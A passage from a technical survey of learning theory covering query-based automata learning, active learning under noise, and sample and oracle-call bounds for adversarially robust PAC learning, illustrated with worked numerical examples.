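Chase and Freitag give another method for learning automata, with a query bound that does not depend on the length of the counterexamples. More generally, they show that a learner with both kinds of query needs only polynomially many queries if and only if the Littlestone dimension and the consistency dimension are both polynomial.

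*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) mentions that researchers have used both kinds of query to extract automata from recurrent neural networks, which process sequences one symbol at a time. A membership query is easy to answer here because one can run the network on any string.

### Searching for what the learner has missed

People who build classifiers often combine labelling with searching. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the example of a hate speech filter. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but an editor can find some with a web search or notice a clear case that the filter missed.

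An ordinary counterexample can be of little use. For example, if the learner's interval is slightly too short, a point just beyond its end may correct almost nothing. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore let the learner submit a set of rules in what they call a search query. The learner receives either an input that every rule in the set gets wrong, along with its correct label, or confirmation that no such input exists.

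The LARCH algorithm works through a series of increasingly complex classes of rules. For intervals, the first class contains only the all-negative rule, the second adds single intervals, and the third adds unions of two. The learner submits to the search all the rules in the current class that fit the data so far. If the search finds an input that all of them get wrong, the class is too simple, and the learner moves to the simplest class with a rule that fits. It then goes through random unlabelled inputs and asks for a label only where the remaining rules disagree. If the search finds nothing, the learner halves its tolerated error, until it reaches ε.

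The first search gives the learner a positive point, which greatly reduces the number of labels it needs. Without one, the target might be a tiny interval anywhere, so the remaining intervals disagree almost everywhere. If all remaining intervals contain a known positive point and differ from the target on at most a fraction r of the inputs, they can disagree only near the target's two ends, on at most 4r of the inputs. The ratio of this region's size to r, here at most 4, is called the disagreement coefficient. Without the known positive point, it can be of order 1/ε.

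For a union of k intervals under the uniform distribution, LARCH needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, which is about 10 for three intervals at 1% error. It also needs on the order of k³·log(1/ε) + k²·log³(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. A second version reduces the labels to order k²·log²(1/ε) but uses a few more searches. If one search takes as much effort as τ labels, a third version searches after every τ labels. Its total effort is at most about twice the combined effort of k searches and the labels it needs.

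Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that searches return the label that the best rule would give, even when ordinary labels are noisy. The previous section showed that an automatic search through noisy data mostly picks out wrong labels. The assumption is more plausible for an editor, who can choose a clear example and ignore doubtful ones.

*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) considers region queries, which ask whether all inputs in a region have the same label. For the single-point rules, these queries would make binary search possible again. The learner could ask whether points 1 to 512 are all negative, then continue with the half that contains the positive point. The learner would need fewer questions because whoever answers does the searching, which requires examining the whole region.

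### Noisy labels

A single wrong label can send a binary search into the wrong half. In the agnostic setting, an active learner still saves labels, but no longer exponentially many. If the best rule in the class has error ν, and ε is much smaller than ν, a passive learner needs order dν/ε² labels to come within ε of that error. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that for every class, the leading term for an active learner is only order dν²/ε².

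The factor ν arises because two rules that each have an error of about ν disagree on at most about 2ν of the inputs. To find out which is better, a learner needs labels only for those inputs. With many rules, however, the inputs on which some pair disagrees may together make up nearly all inputs. Earlier general bounds therefore contained an extra factor such as the disagreement coefficient, which can be as large as about 1/ν and cancel the saving. Hanneke's algorithm removes this factor from the leading term.

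With ν = 5%, ε = 0.1% and all constants set to 1, the leading term falls from 50,000 labels per unit of d to 2,500. The bound also has terms that grow more slowly as ε shrinks, but these are still substantial for some classes. For example, learning intervals takes on the order of 1/ε labels even without noise.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) settled what passive learners need under a milder kind of noise in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*. In this model the class contains the best possible rule, and labels may be close to coin tosses for some inputs, but such inputs are rare. A parameter α between 0 and 1 measures how rare, with higher values meaning less noise. The optimal number of labels is of order

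(d + log(1/δ)) / ε^(2−α).

At ε = 1% and α = 1/2, this is about 1,000 per unit of d, compared with 100 without noise and 10,000 in the general agnostic setting. The result closed a logarithmic gap that had been open for twenty years. Researchers already knew that active learners need fewer labels than passive ones under this noise once ε is small enough.

Experiments have found smaller benefits. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that active learning improved results by only 1–4% over labelling random inputs. Adding unlabelled data or altered copies of the labelled data to the training set improved results by up to 60%. Active learning still helped a little when combined with these methods, and Werner et al. recommend it only as a last step.

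### Inputs that nobody can label

Membership queries assume that someone can label any input the learner constructs. In 1992, Baum and Lang tested this with handwritten characters. Gourdeau and colleagues report that the learner's images often looked meaningless to the people asked to label them. This can happen when the learner runs a binary search between an image of a 3 and an image of an 8, which produces blends that are neither. The blends get harder to label as the search approaches the boundary, and the learner may discard the correct rule because of a guessed label.

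The queries on the larger circle have the same weakness. They saved the learner almost a thousand labels, but if all real inputs lie on the smaller circle, the points it asked about may have no correct label.

When inputs are images or text, an adversary that can output any input may also return some that have no correct label. For example, it might return a blend of digits that the hypothesis classifies as a 3, and nobody could say whether that is a mistake. This doesn't happen in Angluin's model, because the target is a rule that labels every input. A program that searches for inputs whose classification is easily changed may find many meaningless ones. Someone then has to separate these from the real errors, and a count of counterexamples doesn't include this work.

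The difficulty does not arise when extracting an automaton from a neural network, because the network gives an output for every string. Random counterexamples and examples from a pool avoid most of it because they come from the same distribution as the real data. In 2013, Awasthi and colleagues proposed another remedy, local membership queries, which let the learner ask only about inputs near the training examples. Similarly, if an attacker can make only small changes to a real input, the original label usually still applies, so nobody has to label the altered version.

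## How many labelled examples it takes to be correct on every allowed change to an input

A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after its pixels are slightly altered, so one labelled example can give the learner the correct label for many inputs. Suppose the learner knows which altered versions an attacker may substitute for each input. It trains on ordinary random examples, but it must output a rule that is correct on every allowed version of nearly every future input.

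In other words, the rule h must have a low robust error, which for a random input x with correct label y and perturbation set U(x) is

P[h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x)].

If U(x) contains only x itself, this is the ordinary error.

The obvious method is robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM), which picks the rule in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Engineers approximate it with adversarial training, in which they search for altered training inputs that a neural network gets wrong and train the network on them. Robust ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it always outputs a rule from the class, and for some classes this restriction makes it useless however many examples it has. A majority vote over many robust ERMs avoids this problem. Two papers proved in 2026 that, in the worst case, the vote needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary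 learning.

### Classes for which one robust ERM is enough

In the threshold example, suppose the attacker can move a point by up to 20 places, and no inputs fall on the 20 points on either side of the true threshold. A positive example at point 700 then shows that all points from 680 to 720 are positive, so the learner can set its threshold 20 places below the smallest positive example. The attacker can cause errors only on positive points smaller than any the learner has seen, so the argument from the first section applies unchanged. With 95% confidence, 300 examples give a robust error of at most 1%.

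Rules with a flat boundary behave the same way. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, measure how hard robust learning is by the VC dimension of the patterns of robust errors a class can make. They show that for flat boundaries and changes of limited size, this dimension equals the ordinary VC dimension, so the usual bounds on the number of examples hold for robust ERM.

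For other classes and attackers, their measure can be larger or smaller than d. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives an extreme case in which robustness makes learning easier. The class contains every possible rule, so d is infinite, but the attacker can turn any input into any other. Only the two rules that give every input the same label can withstand this attacker, and if one of them has no robust error, a single example shows which.

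### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

The main negative result of Montasser and colleagues concerns a class with VC dimension 1. A small version has 300 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every rule in the class labels all 300 inputs positive but has 100 blind spots, which are altered inputs that the rule labels negative. For every choice of 100 inputs, the class contains one rule with a blind spot in each of their perturbation sets, and no two rules share a blind spot.

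The VC dimension is 1 because each point is negative under at most one rule. To label two points in all four ways, the class would need one rule that makes both negative and another that makes only the first negative, so the first point would be negative under two rules.

Now suppose that only 200 of the 300 inputs ever occur, all equally likely and all positive. The rule whose blind spots are near the other 100 has no robust error, but the learner doesn't know which inputs those are. After 100 random examples, it has seen about 79 different inputs. It can pick a rule with no blind spots near these, but the rule's 100 blind spots must then be near the remaining 221 inputs, 121 of which do occur. On average, about 55 of the blind spots are near inputs that occur, so the rule has a robust error of about 27% even though its ordinary error is zero.

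In general, with 3m inputs, any proper learner given m examples has an average robust error of at least 25% for some choice of 2m of those inputs. Each of these classes can be learned with enough examples, but Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every m into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

An improper learner can take the majority vote of any three different rules from the small class. Each point is negative under at most one of them, so the vote is positive everywhere and has no robust error. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, requiring the learner to be proper increases the number of examples needed by at most a factor of log(1/ε).

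### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension d, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner runs robust ERM on every small subset of the training data, each with order d examples. It then uses boosting to select from the resulting rules so that at least 5/9 of those selected are right on each altered version of each training input.

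The perturbation sets may be infinite, but the learner can treat two altered inputs as one if all its rules label them identically. The number of inputs it must distinguish then depends on the dual VC dimension d*, the size of the largest set of rules for which every possible pattern of labels occurs on some input. The learner can also reduce the number of voting rules to on the order of d* without changing the vote's result on the training data. The final vote then depends on only about d·d* training examples. It was not fitted to the remaining examples, so if it is right on all of them, it will probably be right on new inputs too.

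Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs order d·d*/ε examples. For flat boundaries, d* is about as large as d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. When d = 10, d* can be as large as 2,047, so the bound could be about 2,000 times the ordinary one. With m training examples, the learner also makes order m^d calls to robust ERM.

The exponential bound was still the best known when Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) studied a relaxed version of the problem in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*. They compare the learner's error with the error of the best rule when that rule faces an attacker who can make slightly larger changes. Their learner runs robust ERM once against this stronger attacker, then gives each input the label that the resulting rule gives to most of the points around it. The number of examples it needs is linear in d but also grows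 with the number of coordinates of an input. They also found classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn even with this relaxation.

### Voting over resampled data

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the exponential factor with a simple algorithm. Bagging is an old method that trains rules on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. For each rule, Montasser's learner picks a random length t between a quarter of the training set and nearly all of it. It draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples and runs robust ERM on them. The majority vote reaches robust error ε with

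order (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in the realizable case, which here means that some rule in the class has no robust error.

To see why voting helps, suppose the attacker had to choose an altered version of every input before the learner trained. Learning to label these altered inputs would be an ordinary PAC problem with VC dimension d. Robust ERM correctly labels every allowed version of its training inputs, including the chosen ones, so the usual bounds would apply.

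A real attacker sees the finished rule first and can look for that rule's own blind spots. To fool a majority vote, however, it needs a single altered input that at least half of the rules get wrong. If h_S is the rule that robust ERM produces from a random sample S, the two attackers' chances of success on an input depend on different quantities:

- for a single rule, the average over S of max_z 1[h_S(z) ≠ y], where the attacker chooses z after seeing h_S;
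- for the vote, max_z P_S[h_S(z) ≠ y], where one z has to work against many different samples.

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The best z in the second line does not depend on which sample the learner drew, so the attacker could have chosen it before training. In the example with 300 inputs, a single rule has a robust error of about 27%, but each z is a blind spot of only one rule.

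### Why at most 60d training examples are hard

In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently obtained the same realizable bound a month later and also settled the agnostic case. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs robust ERM on the examples it kept. The exact version runs robust ERM on all 2^m subsets of the m training examples and takes a majority vote.

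The proof removes one example at a time and checks whether the vote trained on the others is right on every allowed version of the removed example. The example is hard if the vote gets any of these versions wrong, and q is the number of hard examples. For each hard example, the proof picks one altered version that the vote gets wrong, called its witness. It then counts the subsets that produce errors on these witnesses.

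1. Half of all subsets omit a given hard example, and these are the subsets that vote when it is removed. Since the vote gets the witness wrong, at least half of their rules do too. So at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets produce a rule that is wrong on this witness.
2. Averaged over all subsets, a rule is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q witnesses. This average would be impossible if fewer than 1/16 of the subsets produced rules that were wrong on at least q/5 witnesses.
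3. The rules cannot make errors in every combination. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q witnesses when q is at least d. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from a fraction of at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
4. A rule is never wrong on the witness of an example it trained on, because robust ERM gets all allowed versions of its training inputs right. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so.

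Steps 3 and 4 together give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,600, so the inequality fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that for every d, q is at most 60d.

This holds for any training set that some rule in the class fits robustly, regardless of the size of the training set or the perturbation sets. A new random input is no different from a training example that the learner has removed, so the expected robust error of the vote is at most about 60d/m. About 6,000 examples per unit of d are therefore enough for an expected robust error of 1%, although short proofs like this one usually give constants that are too high. To get a guarantee that holds with confidence 1−δ, rather than only on average, the learner trains votes on training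 sets of many different sizes and combines them in a final vote.

The bound cannot improve in general, because with U(x) = {x} the task is ordinary PAC learning. A learner that knows the altered versions therefore needs the same number of examples in the worst case as an ordinary PAC learner. An attacker who can only alter inputs the learner has drawn can't show it a rare kind of input it hasn't drawn yet, so the learner still has to wait for one to turn up. Random counterexamples, by contrast, can come from anywhere.

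For some classes, the same approach works with a proper learner. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number k, the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of rules, some rule in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them disagree with it. Order (d·k·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples are then enough for a proper learner. For thresholds, k is 2 because the median threshold gives the majority vote. In the class with 300 inputs, k is about as large as the number of rules, because the majority is positive everywhere with at most one rule disagreeing at each point, but no rule in the class is positive everywhere.

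### When no rule is fully robust

Even when a class contains the true rule, every rule in it can have a robust error above zero. This was the case for the thresholds in the first section, where the lowest possible robust error was 3.9%. The robust task is then agnostic, even though the ordinary task is realizable.

Let R* be the lowest robust error of any rule in the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner has, with probability at least 1−δ, a robust error of at most

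R* + C · (√(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m),

where C is a constant. This matches the best possible bound for ordinary agnostic learning up to the constant. When R* is zero, it becomes the realizable bound. With R* = 3.9%, the leading term for coming within 1% of the best rule is about 390 examples per unit of d if C is 1, compared with 100 for the ordinary realizable task.

The learner keeps the share of rules that label an input positive, averaged over training sets of different lengths, because a simple majority vote is too crude here. It uses about a third of the data to choose how large that share must be to predict "positive". Montasser's agnostic bound, which comes from a general conversion of the realizable learner, has an extra logarithmic factor.

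### How many times the learner must run robust ERM

Training a rule on each of the 2^m subsets is infeasible, but a random selection of subsets is usually enough. Because the attacker can search all inputs for one where the selected rules' vote differs from the full vote, the selection has to match the full vote closely on every input at once, which takes on the order of d* rules. The learner can train these rules in parallel, whereas the boosting in the 2019 method has to train its rules one after another.

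| Learner | Examples for robust error ε, realizable case | Robust ERM runs |
|---|---|---|
| One robust ERM | For some classes, no number is enough | 1 |
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | d·d*/ε, up to logarithms | Order m^d |
| Montasser, 2026 | Order d/ε | Order d* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, exact vote | Order d/ε | 2^m for one vote |

The second and third columns leave out the dependence on δ.

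Montasser also proved that a learner that can access its class only through robust ERM can need at least d* runs of it. For every d and any number of examples fixed in advance, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner limited to d* − 1 runs has robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however it combines the resulting rules. On these classes, the learner needs at least 2,047 runs at d = 10 and more than two million at d = 20. Montasser notes that in ordinary PAC learning, a vote of three rules is enough to achieve the optimal number of examples.

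In the construction for d = 1, each input has a default label, and at most one rule gives it a different label. Suppose the learner has run robust ERM twice and received rules 1 and 2. Input A is positive by default, and only rule 1 labels it negative. Input B is negative by default, and only rule 2 labels it positive. Rule 1 therefore labels both inputs negative, rule 2 labels both positive, and every other rule, including the target, labels A positive and B negative.

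Neither rule helps the learner tell A from B, so it has to guess their labels. A third rule would break the tie, and d* is 3 for this class. For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 rules can dissent on an input, so the adversary can divide any 2^(d+1) − 2 rules into two groups of dissenters and produce the same tie. Montasser includes so many rules that robust ERM is unlikely to return the target by chance. The inputs come in many separately shuffled blocks, so training examples from one block do not reveal which input is A in another.

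Many practical classes are far from this worst case. For flat boundaries, d* equals d, and for feed-forward networks with simple on/off units, d* is at most a fixed power of d. But each run must solve robust ERM exactly, which can be hard.

### Distributions on which robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues found long before these results that robustness can require more data. Their 2018 paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a simple model in which each input is a list of p numbers. Each of the two labels has a template, and one template is the negative of the other. An input is its label's template plus random noise in every coordinate. The template's entries are typically of size 1, and the noise has standard deviation proportional to p^(1/4). The attacker can change every coordinate by up to r.

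The learner can reverse the signs of the examples with the negative label, average all the examples, and use the result as weights. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy of 99%, because the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels out when the learner adds up thousands of them. But the attacker can push every coordinate against the sign of its weight, even where the weight is mostly noise, so the effects of these pushes add up. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the learner needs on the order of r²√p examples once r is large enough to matter.

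Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each template entry is 1 or −1, the noise has standard deviation 5 and r is 1/4. With one training example, the weighted sum for a positive input is about 10,000 on average, and the attacker can lower it by about 10,200. The ordinary error is well below 1%, but the robust error is about one half. Three examples bring the robust error below 1%. With 100 million coordinates and a noise standard deviation of 50, one example still gives good ordinary accuracy, but this method needs about 120 examples for robust accuracy.

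Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. With fewer than order r²√p/log p examples, the expected robust error of any learner, including one that takes a vote over many rules, is close to one half. The bound assumes that the template could be almost anything, so a learner with good prior information about it might need fewer examples.

The gap depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every coordinate is either 1 or −1 and agrees with the template slightly more than half the time. Linear rules again need many more examples to be robust. But if the learner first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough. They also found that adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black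 or white. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

An adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 classified almost all training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images, which was the best published result at the time. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy without an attack stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than accuracy under attack did.

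These findings are compatible with the 2026 theorems because a PAC bound describes the hardest distribution for a class. There, ordinary learning already needs order d/ε examples, and robust learning needs at most a constant factor more. On an easier distribution, ordinary learning may need only one example, while robust learning may need any number up to the general bound. For linear rules with 10,000 coordinates and 1% error, d/ε is about a million, far more than the one example for ordinary accuracy and the three for robust accuracy.

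*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows a larger gap even when some linear rule has no robust error. The paper considers data in which the distance between the two groups is a fixed fraction of the overall spread. A standard method that puts the boundary as far as possible from both groups has an ordinary error of order 1/n after n examples, regardless of the number of coordinates p. But for any learner and any n, some distribution of this kind leaves the learner with a robust error of at least order p/n.

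An ordinary learner can tilt its boundary slightly without misclassifying anything. But if the gap between the groups is only just wide enough for a robust boundary, a small tilt lets the attacker push some inputs across it. The learner then needs enough examples near the edge of the gap to fix the boundary in every direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a robust error of order 1/n is possible again if the gap is wider than a robust boundary requires by a fixed fraction of the data's spread. The amount of data needed for robustness on a given task therefore depends on how much wider the gap is than a robust boundary requires.

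### One adversarially trained network is not a vote

The 2026 bounds apply to a vote of many rules trained on different samples. They do not apply to a single adversarially trained network, even if its training finds a perfect robust ERM, because that network is one member of its class, like the single rule with 100 blind spots. The bounds also do not explain the 47% on CIFAR-10. A large network's VC dimension can be in the millions, so d/ε can be far larger than the dataset's 50,000 training images.

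It is also unclear whether networks have the weakness that makes voting necessary. Montasser and colleagues built their class for the proof, and in 2019 they left open whether any class of networks used in practice has a similar gap between proper and improper learners. Hanneke and Shaeiri point to robust overfitting, in which longer adversarial training keeps improving robustness on the training data while making it worse on new data. They ask whether a vote over networks, each adversarially trained on a random half of the data, would reduce this overfitting.

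## Learning from an attack procedure when the allowed changes are unknown

Robust ERM checks each rule against every allowed version of the training inputs, so the learners in the previous section had to know the perturbation set. Often nobody can write this set down. For example, an engineer may want a classifier to withstand every imperceptible change to an image. There is no formula for such changes, but there may be a program that finds them. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues worked out what a learner can do with random examples and an attack program but no description of the perturbation set.

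The analysis assumes a perfect attack oracle. The learner can submit any rule and any labelled example, even one outside its training set. The oracle either returns an allowed change to the example that the rule gets wrong or certifies that there is none. An engineer who later wants to protect against rotated images too can keep the same learning algorithm and add a second attack program. The oracle then runs both programs and certifies a rule only if neither finds a mistake.

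### CycleRobust on four examples

The CycleRobust algorithm goes through the training set in order and uses the oracle to attack the current rule at each example. If the attack succeeds, the algorithm gives the altered input, with the original label, to an online learner, which updates the rule. Otherwise, the algorithm moves on to the next example. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. The online learner must be conservative, meaning it changes its rule only after a mistake.

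Suppose the rules are the 1,024 thresholds and the online learner always submits the median of those that remain. The training set consists of the points 300 and 450, both negative, and 620 and 800, both positive. The attacker can move a point by up to 80 places, but the learner does not know this. The run has four successful attacks:

| Pass | Threshold submitted | Example attacked | Oracle's answer | Thresholds left |
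|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 450, negative | 520 | 521 to 1,024 |
| 1 | 772 | 620, positive | 700 | 521 to 700 |
| 2 | 610 | 620, positive | 600 | 521 to 600 |
| 3 | 560 | 620, positive | 550 | 521 to 550 |
| 4 | 535 | All four in turn | No mistake found | Output 535 |

The attacker can move 450 as far as 530 and 620 as far as 540, so only the thresholds from 531 to 540 withstand every attack on the training set. The learner finds one of them with 16 calls but still does not know how far the attacker can move a point.

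### Counting the calls and the examples

Every pass except the last contains at least one successful attack, and each successful attack is a mistake by the online learner. If the class has Littlestone dimension L, Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most L mistakes, so CycleRobust makes at most L + 1 passes. With m training examples, it makes at most m(L + 1) calls to the attack procedure.

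The bound on m comes from the fact that few of the examples affect the result. Suppose we divide the training set into 2L equal blocks. The examples with successful attacks lie in at most L of these blocks. Running CycleRobust on L blocks that contain them would produce the same rule, because the other examples never changed anything. The rule is therefore right on every allowed version of the examples in the remaining L blocks, which played no part in producing it. A rule with robust error above ε passes such a test on m/2 examples with probability below e^(−εm/2), and there are fewer than 4^L ways to choose L blocks out of 2L. The probability of ending up with a bad rule is therefore below

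4^L · e^(−εm/2).

Setting this to δ gives

m = (2/ε)(L ln 4 + ln(1/δ)),

which is of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε. For the 1,024 thresholds at 1% robust error and 95% confidence, m is about 3,400, and the learner makes at most about 37,000 calls.

Thresholds need fewer examples than this. A threshold that is too high fails only on positive inputs, and one that is too low fails only on negative inputs. So the first section's argument for a learner that can err in either direction still applies, whatever the perturbation set, and gives 369 examples. The number of calls falls to about 4,000.

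If examples are plentiful, the learner can make fewer calls by running the attack procedure only once on each example. It goes through fresh examples, updates its rule after each successful attack, and outputs the first rule for which enough attacks in a row fail. For L = 10 and the same error and confidence, 539 failed attacks in a row are enough, so the learner needs at most about 5,900 examples and the same number of calls. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2020 result of theirs that gives similar bounds, of order L·log(L/δ)/ε for both examples and calls.

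### Fewer examples for more calls

L can be much larger than d, and then a bound of order L/ε asks for far more examples than ordinary learning does. Montasser and colleagues therefore give another algorithm, RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries), whose number of examples does not depend on L:

1. It runs CycleRobust on every small subset of the training set and keeps the resulting rules.
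2. For each training example, it collects altered versions that these rules label in different ways.
3. It uses boosting to select rules whose majority vote is right on everything it has collected.

This is the 2019 improper learner with CycleRobust in place of robust ERM. The new difficulty is in the second step, because the oracle only returns inputs that the submitted rule gets wrong. To get the altered versions it needs, the learner submits an artificial rule that correctly labels any input whose pattern of labels is already in the collection and mislabels every other input. This rule gets any altered version with a new pattern wrong, so the oracle has to return one.

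For example, suppose the learner has three rules and an image with a million altered versions. On some versions all three rules are right, as they are on the original. On others only rule 1 is wrong, and on the rest only rule 2 is wrong. The learner starts with the original in its collection. Two calls to the attack procedure produce one version of each missing kind, and a third confirms that there are no other kinds.

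RLUA needs on the order of d·d*²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the dual VC dimension. It makes on the order of 2^(d²·d*²) times L calls, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. For straight lines in a plane, d and d* are both 3, so the first factor is 2^81, or more than 10^24. The factor L appears because each run of CycleRobust can take L + 1 passes.

Montasser and colleagues asked in 2021 whether a polynomial in d and d* could replace the exponential factor. The bagging theorem of August 2026 shows that it can. Bagging needs only about d* runs of robust ERM, and CycleRobust can do these runs because its output is correct on every allowed version of the examples it was given. Each run makes at most L + 1 calls per example, so the total number of calls is L times a polynomial in d and d*, as Montasser points out. The learner no longer runs through all small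 subsets or collects altered versions.

This combination probably needs somewhat more examples than the d/ε of the bagging theorem, because the online learner inside CycleRobust may submit votes over up to order d* members of the class. Such votes have a VC dimension of up to about d·d*, so the theorem gives order d·d*/ε examples, again up to logarithms. For lines in a plane at 1% robust error, with all constants set to 1, this is 900 examples and 2,700·L calls.

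| Learner | Examples | Calls to the attack oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging, perturbation set known | d/ε | None |
| CycleRobust | L/ε | L²/ε |
| One attack per example | L/ε | L/ε |
| RLUA | d·d*²/ε | 2^(d²·d*²)·L |
| Bagging with CycleRobust | d·d*/ε | Polynomial in d and d*, times L |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ.

Bagging also makes the oracle's task more realistic. RLUA's artificial rules don't resemble a trained classifier, so an attack program written for neural networks may be unable to attack them. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that RLUA needs an oracle that accepts rules from a much broader class than the one the learner is studying.

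### What not knowing the perturbation set costs

All the bounds on the number of calls to the attack procedure depend on L. Montasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence entirely, even if it knows the exact distribution of the data.

Their proof uses thresholds. Suppose that only the leftmost and rightmost of the 1,023 points ever occur, each half the time, and that the leftmost is negative and the rightmost is positive. The learner knows this. The attacker can move the leftmost point anywhere to the left of a hidden boundary, and the rightmost point to the boundary or anywhere to its right. The threshold at the boundary has zero robust error. Any rule that labels any of the 1,023 points differently gets at least one altered input wrong, so its robust error is at least 50%.

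The oracle returns the mistake nearest to the point it is attacking. If the learner submits threshold 512 and asks about the leftmost point, the oracle returns 512 when the boundary lies further right, and otherwise certifies the rule. Each call therefore reveals only which side of one particular point the boundary is on, even if the submitted rule is not a threshold. There are 1,022 possible boundaries, so the learner needs 10 calls to be sure of finding the right one. More random examples would not help, because the learner already knows everything they could show.

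By the general theorem, a learner needs at least ½·log₂(T − 1) calls, where T is the largest number of thresholds the class contains, meaning that T of its rules behave like thresholds on some row of T inputs. Since T is at least about log₂ L, every class requires at least order log log L calls. For thresholds themselves, the lower bound is of order L. For other classes, the gap between the upper and lower bounds may be large, since log₂ log₂ L is only about 3 when L is 1,000. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether order L calls are always necessary.

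CycleRobust works if L is finite. If L is infinite, then T is too, and no fixed number of calls to the attack oracle is enough. So a class can be learned from random examples and a perfect attack oracle exactly when it can be learned online with a finite number of mistakes. When the learner knows the perturbation set, a finite VC dimension is enough.

When thresholds can be any real number between 0 and 1, L is infinite, but a learner that knows the perturbation set needs only 300 examples, and no calls to the attack procedure, for 1% robust error with 95% confidence. In the two-point construction, one example of each kind would be enough, because the learner could determine the boundary from the perturbation sets. If the learner doesn't know the perturbation set, no number of examples and calls is enough for every perturbation set.

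The result depends on attacks that leave no gap at the boundary. Suppose the altered negative inputs stay at least 0.001 away from the altered positive ones. The median learner's remaining interval halves with each successful attack but always contains the gap, so at most nine attacks can succeed. The learner does not need to know the gap's width, but unless the width is known, nobody can say in advance how many calls the learner will make. Montasser and colleagues ask for bounds that depend on the perturbation set in this way. Limited precision has a similar effect. Montasser and colleagues mention an earlier efficient algorithm for flat boundaries whose number of calls depends on how many bits the numbers take to write down.

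### The agnostic case

If every rule in the class has some robust error, CycleRobust may never complete a clean pass. Montasser and colleagues give two alternatives. One runs many copies of an online learner and lowers the weight of any copy that an attack fools. Its robust error is at most 2R* + ε, where R* is the lowest robust error in the class. It needs on the order of L·log(1/ε)/ε² examples and about the square of that number of calls to the attack procedure. For the thresholds in the first section, R* is 3.9%, so even with a small ε the bound is slightly above 7.8%.

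The other alternative reaches R* + ε with on the order of d·d*²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. It first finds the largest part of the training set that some rule can fit robustly, by running CycleRobust on all 2^m subsets. Bagging does not remove the need for this search, because CycleRobust can replace robust ERM only on data that some rule fits without error.

### When a change can alter the correct label

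So far an altered input has kept the label of the original. This is reasonable for small changes to photographs of boats and dogs, but a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a rule that still answers "3" is then wrong. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore distinguish two definitions of robust error. The definition used so far, which they call constant-in-the-ball, compares h(z) with the label of the original input. The stricter exact-in-the-ball definition compares it with the label that the target c gives to the altered input z:

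P[h(z) ≠ c(z) for at least one z in U(x)].

The constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions can rank rules in opposite orders. Suppose the target requires three yes/no features to be present, all combinations of features are equally likely, and the attacker can flip one feature. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the target has a robust error of 50%, because the attacker can turn any positive input (one eighth of inputs) negative and any input missing exactly one required feature (three eighths) positive. The rule that labels everything negative has a robust error of 12.5%. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the target always has zero robust error, and the all-negative rule has 50%.

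Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, concludes that which definition to use depends on the task. The constant-in-the-ball definition suits data in which the groups lie far apart, while the exact-in-the-ball definition is better when many inputs lie near the boundary and the rule has to follow it closely. Once the attacker can reach every input, the best rule under the constant-in-the-ball definition gives every input the same label, whereas the exact-in-the-ball definition requires identifying the target exactly.

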